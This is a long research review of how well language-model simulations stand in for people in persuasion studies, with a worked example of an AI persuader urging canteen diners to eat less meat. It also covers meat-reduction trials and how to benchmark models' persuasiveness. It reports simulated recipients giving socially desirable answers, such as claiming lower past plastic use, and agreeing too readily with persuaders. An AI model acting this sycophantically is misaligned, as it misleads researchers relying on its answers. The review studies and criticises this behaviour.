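Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, recruited about 1,200 American adults and tried to persuade them to do more for the climate and use less plastic. They then created a simulated twin of each participant by giving a language model that person's traits. A program assembled a third group of 1,200 invented personas from lists of names, jobs, hobbies and views on climate change. All three groups answered the same questions before and after the persuasion attempt.

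Some participants read a fixed text. Others had a chat of up to five rounds with a language model, and the rest had a personalised chat, in which the model spent the first two rounds asking about things like age and hobbies. Each format had four versions, which asked people to picture their future selves, made a moral appeal, gave practical instructions, or used whatever approach the model chose. After removing careless and incomplete responses, the team analysed 1,129 people and the same number of twins.

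On a 100-point scale of belief in climate change, the twins ended about 7.5 points higher than the people, and the invented personas about 11.1 points higher. The analysis compares people and simulations with the same initial score, so different starting points don't explain these gaps. With all three groups pooled, the ordinary chat raised belief by 3.2 points more than the fixed text did. The error from replacing people with twins was therefore more than twice as large as an effect a researcher might want to measure.

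The results on intentions are closer to what the meat study measured. On a scale from 1 to 5, intention to act rose by about 0.03 points among people who had the ordinary chat, 0.54 among the twins and 0.94 among the invented personas. The twins also started at about 3.9, compared with 3.5 for the people they copied, so a list of traits wasn't enough to reproduce even the initial answers.

Doudkin and colleagues asked participants before and after the chat how much single-use plastic they used. A short conversation can't change what someone has already used, and people's answers stayed the same, but the twins' answers fell by about a full point on the five-point scale. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the model was giving socially desirable answers. If so, some of the rise in intentions probably has the same cause.

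*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) also pairs each person with a tailored simulation, and shows both of them comments from an online debating forum. The models changed their positions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their average change can still be larger than people's. For example, if 10 people in 100 move by 30 points, the average change is 3 points, and if 60 simulations in 100 move by 10 points, it is 6.

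### Four strategies are too few for a correlation

A team using simulations to screen ways of talking about meat may not mind exaggerated changes, as long as the approach that works best in the simulation also works best with people. Doudkin and colleagues correlated the average results of the four strategies in people with those in the invented personas. The correlation was −0.89 for final belief in climate change and −0.91 for final support for climate policy. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that the strategies that worked best on the personas tended to work worst on people.

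But these correlations rest on four pairs of numbers. With four pairs of roughly bell-shaped scores and no real relationship, every correlation from −1 to +1 is equally likely. The probability of getting one at least as far from zero as r is then simply

p = 1 − |r|,

so a correlation of −0.89 has a p-value of 0.11. To pass the usual threshold of 0.05, a correlation has to be beyond 0.95 in either direction.

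One correlation was statistically significant, the one for the change in reported plastic use (−0.966, p = 0.034). The team's method calls for correlations of the starting scores, final scores and changes for each outcome. That makes 23 correlations, since two of the nine outcomes have only a final score, and about one of them would pass the significance threshold by chance. The team also cites this correlation as evidence that the personas overestimate effects, but the evidence for that is in the averages, since a correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes.

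The simulation also had few differences to reproduce, because people responded weakly and almost equally to all four strategies. Picturing one's future self was the only strategy that significantly raised people's intention to eat less meat, and only in the personalised chat (p = 0.04). If the human averages differ mainly by chance, even a perfect simulation can't predict their order.

A better test needs more strategies. A team needs about 14 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7, and about 29 if the true correlation is 0.5. Random error in the human averages raises both numbers. Testing this many strategies is expensive because each needs its own group of people, but a smaller test cannot reliably show whether a simulation ranks arguments correctly.

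### How people's beliefs move during a conversation

Moore and colleagues questioned people after each of GPT-5's four messages and sorted 84 of them into two groups. About half barely changed their views. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then partly reverted and levelled off. A simulated recipient that changed steadily by the average amount would not reproduce this pattern. In the Mannheim study, by contrast, the average intention rose after about round three.

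The two groups may not be two kinds of people. The sorting method returns as many groups as the researchers request, and Moore and colleagues say that the groups mostly reflect how far people's beliefs moved. All 84 conversations were about one claim, that social media are making people stupid. GPT-5 always argued for the side further from the person's starting belief, so people who started near either end of the scale had the most room to move. More than half started at 65 or above, and those who started higher were more likely to be in the group that moved a lot.

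Answering the same question after every message may itself have affected how people's intentions changed. One way to test this is to question half of the human participants only before and after the conversation, and check whether their final answers differ from those of the rest.

### A persuader without arguments

Moore and colleagues compared how much GPT-5 and their naive persuader, which only restates its position, changed simulated recipients' beliefs on 27 claims with matched starting beliefs.

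The ordinary recipient was a language model with a short instruction to reply as the participant and report its belief. On a scale from 0 to 1, its belief moved 0.076 further with the naive persuader than with GPT-5. For a second version, which was also given a list of related beliefs, the difference was 0.098. In one case, about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the ordinary recipient's belief changed by 0.003 with GPT-5 and by 0.89 with the naive persuader.

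These averages count movement in both directions, so a recipient that reacted against the persuader and moved away from its position would also raise them. The naive persuader still did well when only movement in the direction it argued for counted. Moore and colleagues compared it with five strong models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in 405 conversations per persuader with each recipient. It ranked second of six with the ordinary recipient and first with the one that was given the related beliefs.

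A team that ranked persuaders with either of these recipients would conclude that repeating a sentence works better than almost anything a leading model can write. The Mannheim Recipients have much fuller personas, which may make them more resistant, but nobody has tried a naive persuader on them.

### A recipient with a network of beliefs

Moore and colleagues built a third recipient that keeps its beliefs outside the language model, in a Bayesian network. The network is a set of statements, each with a probability, connected by links that specify how believing one statement affects the probability of another. For the canteen, the main statement could be "I should eat less meat", and a related one could be "A lunch without meat keeps you going all afternoon."

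After each message, the program takes three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five separate arguments. It notes which beliefs each argument addresses, how relevant it is to them, how strongly it supports the persuader's side, and how much it relies on reasoning, emotion or the speaker's credibility.
2. The program updates the probabilities with a fixed formula.
3. A language model writes the reply, based on the new probabilities and the conversation so far.

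For an argument that supports the persuader, the second step multiplies the odds of the related belief by

1 + (φ/3) × r × 2(s − 0.5),

where φ is the argument's rhetorical force for this recipient, r its relevance and s its support for the persuader's side, with r and s between 0 and 1. Suppose the Persuader mentions the protein in lentils, and this argument has a force of 1, a relevance of 0.9 and a support of 0.9. The factor is then 1.24. If the man gave the statement about lunch a probability of 0.30, it rises to 0.35.

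The link passes part of this change on to his overall agreement that he should eat less meat. If he would agree with a probability of 0.66 when the statement about lunch is true and 0.34 when it is false, one good point about lentils raises his overall agreement from 0.436 to 0.451, or about 1.5 points out of 100.

The network did better than the two ordinary recipients on most of the tests:

| | Ordinary model | Model shown related beliefs | Belief network |
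|---|---|---|---|
| Extra movement for the naive persuader | +0.076 | +0.098 | −0.069 |
| Rank of the naive persuader among six | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Average gap between arguing for and against | 0.154 | 0.236 | 0.077 |
| Human-likeness, rated by GPT-5.4 (0 to 100) | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| Error in predicting people's beliefs | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1429 |

The order of the stronger persuaders also changed with the recipient. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less persuasive with the belief network than with the other two recipients. The choice of recipient alone can therefore change which model looks most dangerous.

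Some of the network's success comes from its design. Under the instructions for the first step, bare assertions don't count as reasoning, and a sentence that only restates the claim also contains little emotion or credibility. Such a sentence therefore has almost no force, and the formula hardly changes any belief in response. People probably need reasons too, but repetition alone may also move them a little. Moore and colleagues never tried the naive persuader on people, so the study has no measure of how much.

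The human-likeness ratings are weak evidence as well, because the judge is a language model. It gave real people 80.0, slightly less than it gave the network. The network's beliefs and links also come from language models, and researchers would have to build a new network for every claim.

### A near-tie in predicting people

The last row of the table shows the study's closest equivalent to a direct test against individual people. In the 84 conversations about social media, people also rated several related beliefs. The researchers gave each simulated recipient a person's starting beliefs, ran three new conversations, and measured how far its final beliefs were from those of people who had started with similar beliefs.

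The three recipients were almost equally accurate. The best and worst differed by 0.0025, a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result and do not treat it as clear evidence that the network is more accurate.

Using other people as the predictors gave an error of 0.1507, slightly worse than any of the simulations, but a lower error doesn't show that the simulations are more realistic than people. If final beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, always guessing the average gives an average error of 0.80σ. Guessing a randomly chosen person's answer gives an average error of 1.13σ, because that person's answer varies too. A simulated recipient that always gives a typical answer can therefore have a smaller error than a real person, even though it lacks the variety of real people.

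The near-tie also shows a limit of this kind of test. The ordinary recipient predicted people about as well as the network did, yet even a persuader with no arguments persuaded it. GPT-5 was the persuader in all the human conversations, so they couldn't show how a recipient would respond to worse persuasion.

### Recipients that follow an equation

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, take a simpler route to an explicit belief. They tell the model which mathematical rule to follow when it revises its opinion. One rule describes someone who changes less than the evidence warrants:

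new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × belief according to Bayes' rule.

Suppose the man in the canteen gives a claim a probability of 0.2 and then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule would raise his probability to 0.5. With χ at 0.7, it rises only to 0.29. A researcher can make him more stubborn by raising χ, which is more precise than adding "stubborn" to his persona.

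Cheng and colleagues tested this on transcripts of old London criminal trials, with the model playing the court. Large models, but not small ones, could follow the rules from instructions alone. Further training reduced the small models' error by 26.5 percent in settings they hadn't trained on. The tests measured how well the models followed the equations, so even a perfect score would not show that people follow them. To use the method for conversations about eating less meat, a team would first have to estimate χ from human conversations.

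### People and models judge single arguments differently

A simulated recipient can change its mind by the right amount and still respond to the wrong arguments. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied this using ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the replies that change their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. They told eight models to play the poster and decide whether each reply had changed their view.

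The models were wrong about 41 to 46 percent of the time. Half of the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

Part of this poor agreement is probably due to the difficulty of the task. The models saw only the post and the reply, and a poster may ignore a good reply or forget to mark it. Chen and colleagues did not have other people guess the outcomes, so it is unclear how much better a person would do. However, the models agreed with one another (kappas from 0.190 to 0.548) more than with the posters. Adding a second model as a recipient therefore gives less reassurance than it seems, because both models may make the same mistakes.

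Some differences between the models and people could mislead a team choosing arguments. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42 percent of the posters but only 24 percent of the models on average, although there were only about 60 such replies. The models also gave more weight than people did to personal experience and expertise. A simulated canteen conversation might therefore overstate the effect of a Persuader mentioning its nutrition degree and understate the effect of an emotional story about a calf.

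The wording of the task also had a large effect. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became harder to persuade. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly accepted 37.6 percent of all replies and wrongly rejected 8.0 percent. As an observer, it wrongly accepted 8.6 percent and wrongly rejected 38.2 percent. Playing the person seems to make a model more likely to agree with whoever is talking to it, but asking Gemini to predict as an observer replaced wrong acceptances with about as many wrong rejections.

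### Replacing a rational program with people

A simulated recipient can also be too strict. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders play a game in which they try to get a recipient to choose one of three policy proposals. The recipient doesn't know some facts about the proposals. It picks the persuader's favourite if the persuader reveals the right two facts, but picks another proposal if the persuader reveals everything. In the harder version, the persuader has to ask what the recipient knows and wants.

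The first recipient was a program that weighed the facts by fixed preferences and ignored everything else. In the harder version, o3 persuaded it in 6 percent of games, while human persuaders succeeded in 29 percent. The researchers then replaced the program with people told to follow assigned preferences. With these recipients, o3 succeeded in 51 percent of games and human persuaders in 34 percent. When the recipients used their own preferences, o3 succeeded in 43 percent and human persuaders in 37 percent.

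o3 now led the human persuaders, reversing the earlier order. Neither of its leads in these harder games was statistically reliable, but its own rise from 6 to 51 percent is far too large to dismiss. The researchers also calculated that the program, given what o3 told the people with assigned preferences, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2 percent of those games.

People were easier to persuade than the program for several reasons, not all of which were mistakes. They often volunteered what they wanted, so o3 hardly had to ask. If two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, while a person could switch as a favour to the persuader. People could also be persuaded to care about something else, whereas the program's preferences were fixed.

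The researchers dropped 182 of the 413 human games with assigned preferences, and 224 of the 422 with people's own preferences, because the recipient's first choice did not fit those preferences. The smallest remaining group had 18 games. The people who remained were probably more careful than average, and may be harder to sway with rhetoric.

Telling a simulated recipient to be perfectly rational, as Cheng and You do, may make a persuader look harmless when it would persuade real people. A belief network could have the same fault, since it cannot represent someone who agrees to a request because he likes the colleague making it.

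### How to check a recipient against people

For the meat study, these studies suggest running a modest number of conversations between the Persuader and people, asking those people the intention questions before the first message and after each later one, and then trying to reproduce the results with simulated Recipients.

A simulated recipient should first be given the starting beliefs of the person it represents. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, models that did not receive a person's initial belief failed entirely to predict the later one. The man's persona should therefore include the intention he reported before lunch, as well as his age and income. Stating that intention as a score may keep the model's later answers too close to that number, so a description in words, such as "has no plans to eat less red meat", is also worth trying.

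Errors can build up over several rounds, because the Recipient's belief after round one is the starting point for round two. To find the source of the errors, the team can run the simulation in two ways. In the first, the Recipient goes through all five rounds on its own. In the second, it receives the real conversation and the person's real score up to a given round, and predicts only the next score. If only the second way produces scores close to people's real ones, the Recipient handles single messages well but accumulates errors over a whole conversation.

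The team should then compare how people's and Recipients' scores change from round to round, including the share whose scores barely change, the round with the largest change, and how much of that change later disappears. If half the people stay within 0.3 points of their starting score but only a tenth of the Recipients do, the simulation is wrong even if both groups gain 0.5 points on average.

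Some of the conversations should use a naive persuader, and some should argue for eating as much meat as ever. People need to take part in both kinds, since otherwise the team has to assume how they would react. It also helps to include a question whose true answer the conversation can't change, such as how often the person ate meat last week. If the Recipient reports a lower number after an argument for eating less meat, the drop reflects a tendency to give agreeable answers.

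Finally, the team should hold back half of the human data until the end and use only the other half to adjust the persona, the wording or a setting such as χ. Otherwise it may tune the Recipient to the quirks of a few dozen people. Ideally, the held-back half also includes arguments that did not appear in the other half, because the simulation is meant to predict reactions to new arguments.

The number of people needed depends on what the team is checking. If changes in intention have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average change among 60 people has a standard error of about 0.15, which is small enough to detect a Recipient that moves by half a point too much. To tell apart two approaches that differ by 0.3 points, the team needs about 250 people for each. Checking the size of the change therefore takes far fewer people than checking the ranking of approaches, but a screening study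 depends on the ranking.

### Simulation as a first screen

Like the Mannheim team, Doudkin and colleagues see a use for simulations as a first step before a human trial. If a team has 20 ideas but only enough money to test five, a simulation is useful as long as it helps them choose better than they would at random.

How much a screen helps depends on the correlation between simulated and human results and on how much the ideas' true effects differ. If both sets of results follow bell curves, the best of 20 ideas in the simulation will on average be 1.87 × r standard deviations better than a random choice, where r is the correlation. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 points and the correlation is 0.5, the screen gains about 0.09 points. It gains nothing if the correlation is zero, and if the correlation is negative, the chosen idea will on average be worse than a random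 choice.

No study here gives a usable estimate of that correlation. Doudkin and colleagues screened seven strategies on 15,000 simulated participants and kept the four that did best. Those four then had almost no effect on people. The study did not test the rejected strategies, which included social norms and scientific information, on people, so we can't tell whether any of them would have worked better.

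Simulations can also make small differences look important. Across the conditions of that study, the change in willingness to share information, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.16 to 0.26 in the invented personas but from about −0.01 to 0.00 in people. A team looking only at the personas would have concluded that one condition clearly worked best, although the conditions barely differed in people.

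The naive persuader and the forum arguments provide the stronger evidence against trusting simulated recipients to screen ideas. A recipient that is persuaded more by a repeated sentence than by GPT-5 will rank ideas badly, and screening with one that undervalues emotional appeals will tend to discard those appeals before any person hears them. A team can test for the first fault in an afternoon, but needs human data to test for the second.

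For now, simulated conversations are most useful for finding faults that don't depend on a realistic Recipient, such as a Persuader that strays from its task, invents facts or starts to lecture. A team that also wants to use them to choose ideas should include some of the rejected ideas in the human trial. If the trial has room for five ideas, the team could test the three that did best in simulation and two drawn at random from the other 17. Over several trials, it would learn whether the ideas that do best in simulation also do better with people.

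## From stated intention to eating less meat

A human trial can show whether an argument that worked on simulated Recipients also works on people. But if it ends with the intention questions, it can't show whether the participants went on to eat less meat. Most experiments in which people discuss food with a language model end at about that point.

### What conversations with models have done to people

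Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, asked 101 people for their views on meat before and after a brief conversation with ChatGPT-4o. After the conversation, participants were less committed to eating meat and believed less strongly that it is necessary and natural, but their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not weaken.

A model can dispute the claim that people need meat by listing other sources of protein, but it can't argue someone out of enjoying a steak, and a short chat doesn't change what that person's friends eat. The beliefs that ChatGPT weakened may influence behaviour less than enjoyment does. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, report that people's behaviour correlates at .30 with how pleasant they find it and at only .19 with how useful or harmful they think it is.

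The study had no control group, so some of the change might have happened without ChatGPT's arguments. A few minutes of thinking about meat could weaken someone's commitment to it, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Guessing probably isn't the whole explanation, since participants who only wanted to please the researchers could have lowered their ratings of all four beliefs. Even a statistically significant change can be small. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average change of 0.2 points would be significant with 101 people.

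In *Should I go vegan* (Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi and colleagues, 2025), people discussed an everyday dilemma, such as whether to switch to a vegan diet, with either GPT-4 or another person who knew nothing about them. GPT-4 came across as more persuasive and more empathetic, while the human persuaders were better at finding out new things about the person they were talking to. But these are impressions of the persuader, and someone could think a colleague made an excellent case for a meatless lunch and still order meat.

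Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, measured intention in about two dozen people who meant to improve their diet within six months but not within the next 30 days. Each participant talked for about ten minutes with a plain Llama model and, separately, with a version given instructions and examples from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people work through their own reasons for changing. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their diet immediately. Ratings rose after both conversations, but more after the one with the counselling version.

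In the study by Bak and colleagues, participants' knowledge and their views on the risks, benefits and obstacles did not change. In the Mannheim simulation, by contrast, attitude and intention rose and fell almost together. An argument that gets people to act on what they already believe could therefore be hard to recognise in such a simulation. However, the participants in Bak and colleagues' study discussed sugar, salt, fat and vegetables, and the researchers did not check later whether anyone's diet had changed.

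Larger controlled trials have given mixed results. In Doudkin and colleagues' experiment, only one of four strategies raised people's intention to eat less meat, and only in the personalised chat. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) assigned 576 Americans to a spoken conversation with one of four animated characters (including a beluga whale and a likeness of Greta Thunberg), a typed conversation with a chatbot, or no conversation. Participants then chose between products on a screen but did not buy anything.

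All four characters led to more sustainable choices than no conversation did. They outperformed the typed chatbot by nearly the same margin, so the chatbot seems to have had almost no effect. This is discouraging for a method that tests typed messages.

Two months later, after another session with the same character, only the whale group still chose more sustainably than the group without a conversation. By then half of the participants had dropped out, and the whale had not done reliably better than the other characters.

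### What the 28 percent figure means

Ahnert and colleagues write that intentions account for 28 percent of the variance in health behaviour. A review led by McDermott (2016) gives the same share for many kinds of behaviour, based on an average correlation of .53. Conner and Norman calculate a lower average correlation of .42 from 465 studies, which corresponds to about 18 percent of the variance.

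The 28 percent figure describes a correlation between people's intentions and their behaviour, so it does not measure how much behaviour changes when intentions change. Suppose half of the canteen's regulars intend to avoid meat and mostly do, while the other half intend to eat it and mostly do. Intention and behaviour are then strongly correlated. If a talk raised everyone's intention score by one point without changing what anyone ate, the correlation would be just as strong. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, make the same point about correlational studies in general.

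Habit can create much of the correlation between intention and behaviour. Someone who has eaten little meat for years will probably both intend to eat little next month and do so. When researchers take past behaviour into account, the average correlation falls to .22, which means intention accounts for about 5 percent of the remaining variance in behaviour.

To learn what happens when intentions change, researchers have to change them in one randomly chosen group and compare its later behaviour with another group's. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in raising intentions. Rhodes and Dickau did the same for exercise in 2012, and McDermott's review covers exercise and healthy eating. The table gives the average differences between the groups in standard deviations:

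| Review | Experiments | Difference in intention | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Behaviour changed by between a third and two thirds as much as intention. Even this may overstate the effect of intention, because these programmes can also change behaviour in other ways, such as by giving people confidence. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments in which intention hardly changed (0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20. Compared with those, the 47 experiments that succeeded in changing intention changed it by an extra 0.59 and behaviour by an extra 0.16, a ratio of 0.27 (its closeness to 28 percent is a coincidence). This ratio is rough because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways.

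Changes in attitude probably affect meat eating less than they affect many other behaviours. Conner and Norman report that such changes have less effect when people are supposed to do less of something, and less effect on frequent behaviours such as eating than on rare ones such as cancer screening.

Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are stable. In one study, intention and behaviour correlated at .60 among people whose intentions were stable over time and at .27 among those whose intentions were not. Any new intention is only a few minutes old at the end of a persuasion conversation, so measuring it then doesn't show whether it will last.

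### Persuading people to act

Conversations with models can get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, including one about the suffering of mother pigs. About a fifth of the 14,779 participants were in a control group that discussed a neutral topic with a model instead. The conversations averaged about five turns, similar to the Mannheim ones. People whom the models tried to persuade were more likely to sign than those in the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

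However, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effects on attitudes and signatures correlated at 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and at 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. These correlations are imprecise. With 15 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5.

In the first experiment, telling the model to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but both had about the same effect on signatures. In the second experiment, providing information produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies (16.2 points), while helping people plan when and how they would act produced 21.2.

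If eating works the same way, a team that screens arguments by their effect on opinions could pick the wrong ones. It might keep the facts about lentil protein and discard a question like "Which day this week will you have the stew?" The Mannheim team may be less likely to make this mistake because it tracks intention, which is closer to action than opinion is. Eating less meat also differs from signing a petition, which takes a minute, because it requires a decision at every meal. Hackenburg and colleagues list dieting among the harder behaviours that researchers still need to test.

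They also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. It may therefore be better to concentrate on people who already intend to eat less meat than on people who resist the idea. The first group has less room to rise on the intention scale but may be more likely to change what they eat.

*How can consumer science help the foodservice industry replace meat?*, a review by Baptista, Garnett and Öström, gives some support to this idea. They found that names, labels and information in canteens and restaurants usually affect only people who are already cutting down, and often only while the campaign lasts.

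### Trials that measured what people ate

*Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* summarises a meta-analysis by Green, Smith and Mathur of randomised trials that tried to reduce how much meat and other animal products people eat. To qualify, a trial had to measure consumption itself, not just attitudes, intentions or hypothetical choices, at least a day after the intervention began. Each group needed at least 25 people. Trials that assigned whole classes or similar clusters needed at least 10 clusters in total. Trials also had to be publicly available by December 2023, and those that only encouraged people to swap beef for chicken did not qualify.

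Forty-one studies met these criteria, with 112 interventions between them. The pooled effect was 0.07 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). If people's daily meat consumption has a standard deviation of 60 grams, the effect is a reduction of about 4 grams a day. Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn't Easy* translates it into roughly 50 people approached for each one who eats fewer animal products.

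The reviews of intention experiments suggest a larger change in behaviour. Pabian and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.31 points in their participants' intention scores, so a shift of one point is about 0.76 standard deviations. At Webb and Sheeran's ratio, behaviour should change by about 0.42 standard deviations, or 25 grams a day in the same example. But all 47 of Webb and Sheeran's experiments had succeeded in changing intentions, while many of the meat trials may not have, so the 25-gram estimate describes what might follow a successful conversation rather than what usually follows an attempt.

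When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that had narrowly missed their inclusion criteria, the pooled effect rose to 0.20. Weaker studies therefore seem to overestimate how well these interventions work, which is a reason to be cautious about trials that measure only intentions.

Some of the evaluators' questions about the meta-analysis are fair. One, raised in *Can we do useful meta-analysis? (2025)*, a discussion of two evaluations of the paper, is whether it makes sense to average such different interventions and outcomes. Most of the trials used persuasion, often through leaflets, documentaries or opinion pieces. A conversation might work better because it allows a reply to a person's objections, which a leaflet doesn't. But anyone planning a trial should treat an effect of 0.07 as a realistic possibility and not count on the 19.7 points from the petitions.

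Individual studies show that larger and longer-lasting effects are possible. In an experiment by Jalil and others, a lecture on the health and environmental reasons to eat less meat replaced an ordinary lecture for some students on an economics course. The researchers then tracked what the students ate in the college dining halls. According to *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025), meat consumption fell by 5.6 percentage points among those who heard the lecture, and the reduction lasted three years.

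Hankins and colleagues ran a similar study using café vouchers. In Edinburgh, participants watched a film of about 40 minutes on either renewable energy or the environmental impact of animal farming, and received a voucher for a free sandwich. The café staff, who did not know which film anyone had seen, marked each voucher to show whether the sandwich contained meat. Of those who had seen the farming film, 72.7 percent chose a sandwich without meat, compared with 29.4 percent of those who had seen the renewable energy film.

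That is a striking difference, but it comes from 39 people, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 15 to 72 percentage points. The interval would be wider if the calculation accounted for the researchers randomising whole showings, so that friends who came together saw the same film. A second study, with 102 students, also recorded a single meal. About 20 percent of those who had seen a film on animal farming chose the plant-based menu for a formal dinner, compared with none of the control group.

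### Desirable answers, fading effects and chicken

People who have just heard an argument for eating less meat know which answer would please the person asking, and may give it for that reason. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. Bak and colleagues may have made it worse by watching the conversations live through a shared screen. A control group removes only part of the bias, because participants who chatted about holidays have less reason to claim that they will eat less meat. The extra bias in the persuasion group is then measured as persuasion.

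Food diaries have the same weakness, since participants can leave out meat they ate. Sales records are harder to distort, but participants who know about them can still choose a meatless meal to impress the researchers. The Edinburgh recruitment notice mentioned that the researchers might track the vouchers, and Hankins and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced some participants' choices.

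Even a real reduction in meat eating may not last. *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)*, a randomised trial with 115 people, gave one group free meat substitutes for four weeks, along with recipes and information. Participants had been eating about 130 grams of meat a day. After four weeks, the group given substitutes recorded eating 63 grams a day less in their food diaries than the control group, and after eight weeks, 39 grams less. The effect had apparently shrunk by more than a third within a month of the free food ending, although the confidence intervals overlap and the true decline could be smaller.

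In other studies, only opinions changed. *Testing a novel multicomponent intervention to reduce meat consumption in young men* describes an experiment by Allen and Baines, who told participants that eating meat is typical of people who favour social hierarchy. Participants who rejected hierarchy became more negative about meat, but three weeks later they were eating as much of it as before.

Support from other people may help a change to last. In a trial of the Veggie Challenge, a coaching programme with a mobile app, 1,213 Dutch and Flemish participants took the challenge alone, took it with encouragement to involve friends or family, or served as a control group. ProVeg's *Study finds that friends help sustainable diets last longer* reports that those who took the challenge ate about a quarter less meat than the control group, and that involving friends or family kept the reduction going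 three months later. ProVeg runs the programme and the participants reported their own diets, so the size of the reduction is less certain than it would be with sales records. Still, the result suggests that support from the man's wife could do more to make a change last than anything his colleague says at lunch.

People may also replace one animal product with another. Green and colleagues found a pooled effect of 0.25 in trials aimed only at red and processed meat, more than three times the effect for animal products in general. They suspect that people find a request to eat less red and processed meat easier and more normal. If people eat chicken instead, their health and the climate may benefit, but many more animals may die, because a chicken provides much less meat than a cow. *Consumers' Attitudes towards Animal Suffering* describes a pamphlet experiment in which male students ate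 less meat, poultry and fish, while female students replaced beef with poultry and fish.

The Mannheim questionnaire can show part of this if the team reports the answers for white, red and processed meat separately. Even then, a 1 for white meat means only that the man in the canteen doesn't intend to eat less of it. He might intend to eat the same amount or twice as much. The intention items also leave out fish, eggs and cheese.

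### What a follow-up trial should measure

A canteen that records purchases on staff cards would be a good place for a trial. Researchers could randomly assign consenting employees who eat meat to discuss either eating less meat or a neutral topic with the same model for the same length of time. A third group could read a leaflet with the same facts, to test whether the conversation has any effect beyond that of the facts.

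The main outcome should be the amount of meat in the lunches people buy, with red, white and processed meat recorded separately and fish recorded too. The records should begin at least four weeks before the conversation. *When LLMs Can't Help (2025)* compared daily meal logs from the first and last weeks of a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot. Participants were already using the chatbot in the first week, so the baseline included any early effect, just as the baseline in the Mannheim study includes any effect of the Persuader's opening message.

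The team should also count how often each person comes to the canteen. Otherwise, someone who buys stew on Monday and goes out for a burger on the other four days would look like a success. Card records can't show what people eat in the evening, so a random subset should keep a seven-day food diary before the conversation, four weeks after it and again after three months. The diaries may show whether people who eat less meat at lunch eat more of it at dinner.

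Participants should answer the three intention questions about a week before the conversation, mixed with questions on other subjects so that the purpose is less obvious. They should answer them again right after the conversation, four weeks later and three months later. Researchers should compare the second set of answers with the simulation and use the later ones to see whether the intention lasted. Because answering questions about a behaviour can influence it, half of each group should skip the intention questions. If this half changes its lunches just as much as the other half, the questionnaire isn't responsible for the effect.

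Purchases should be tracked for at least three months and preferably a year, since the records cost little once the system is in place. Purchase records also make dropout less of a problem. *Whale You Go Green?* lost half of its participants in about two months, and those who return for later surveys may be the most enthusiastic. A canteen card keeps recording lunches even when participants stop answering emails, and the analysis should include everyone assigned to a group.

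The expected effect determines how many people the trial needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 15.7/d² people. That is about 250 for an effect of 0.25 and 3,200 for an effect of 0.07. Good records of people's meat purchases before the conversation reduce these numbers. If purchases before and after the conversation correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones roughly halves the numbers, to about 130 and 1,600. A single canteen could run the smaller trial, but the larger one would need a chain of canteens.

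## What the scores say about a model's power to persuade

Developers and regulators want to measure how good a particular model is at changing minds. To see whether simulations can do this, Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published persuasion tests, including the meat test, on the same fifteen models. If the tests all measure persuasiveness, they should rank the models in roughly the same order.

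### Nine tests of fifteen models

The models range from Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the Mannheim models, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. The team chose tests whose published code it could run and left out tournaments, where a model's score depends on which other models take part. GPT-4.1-mini played the recipient in every test that needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge in every test that needed a judge.

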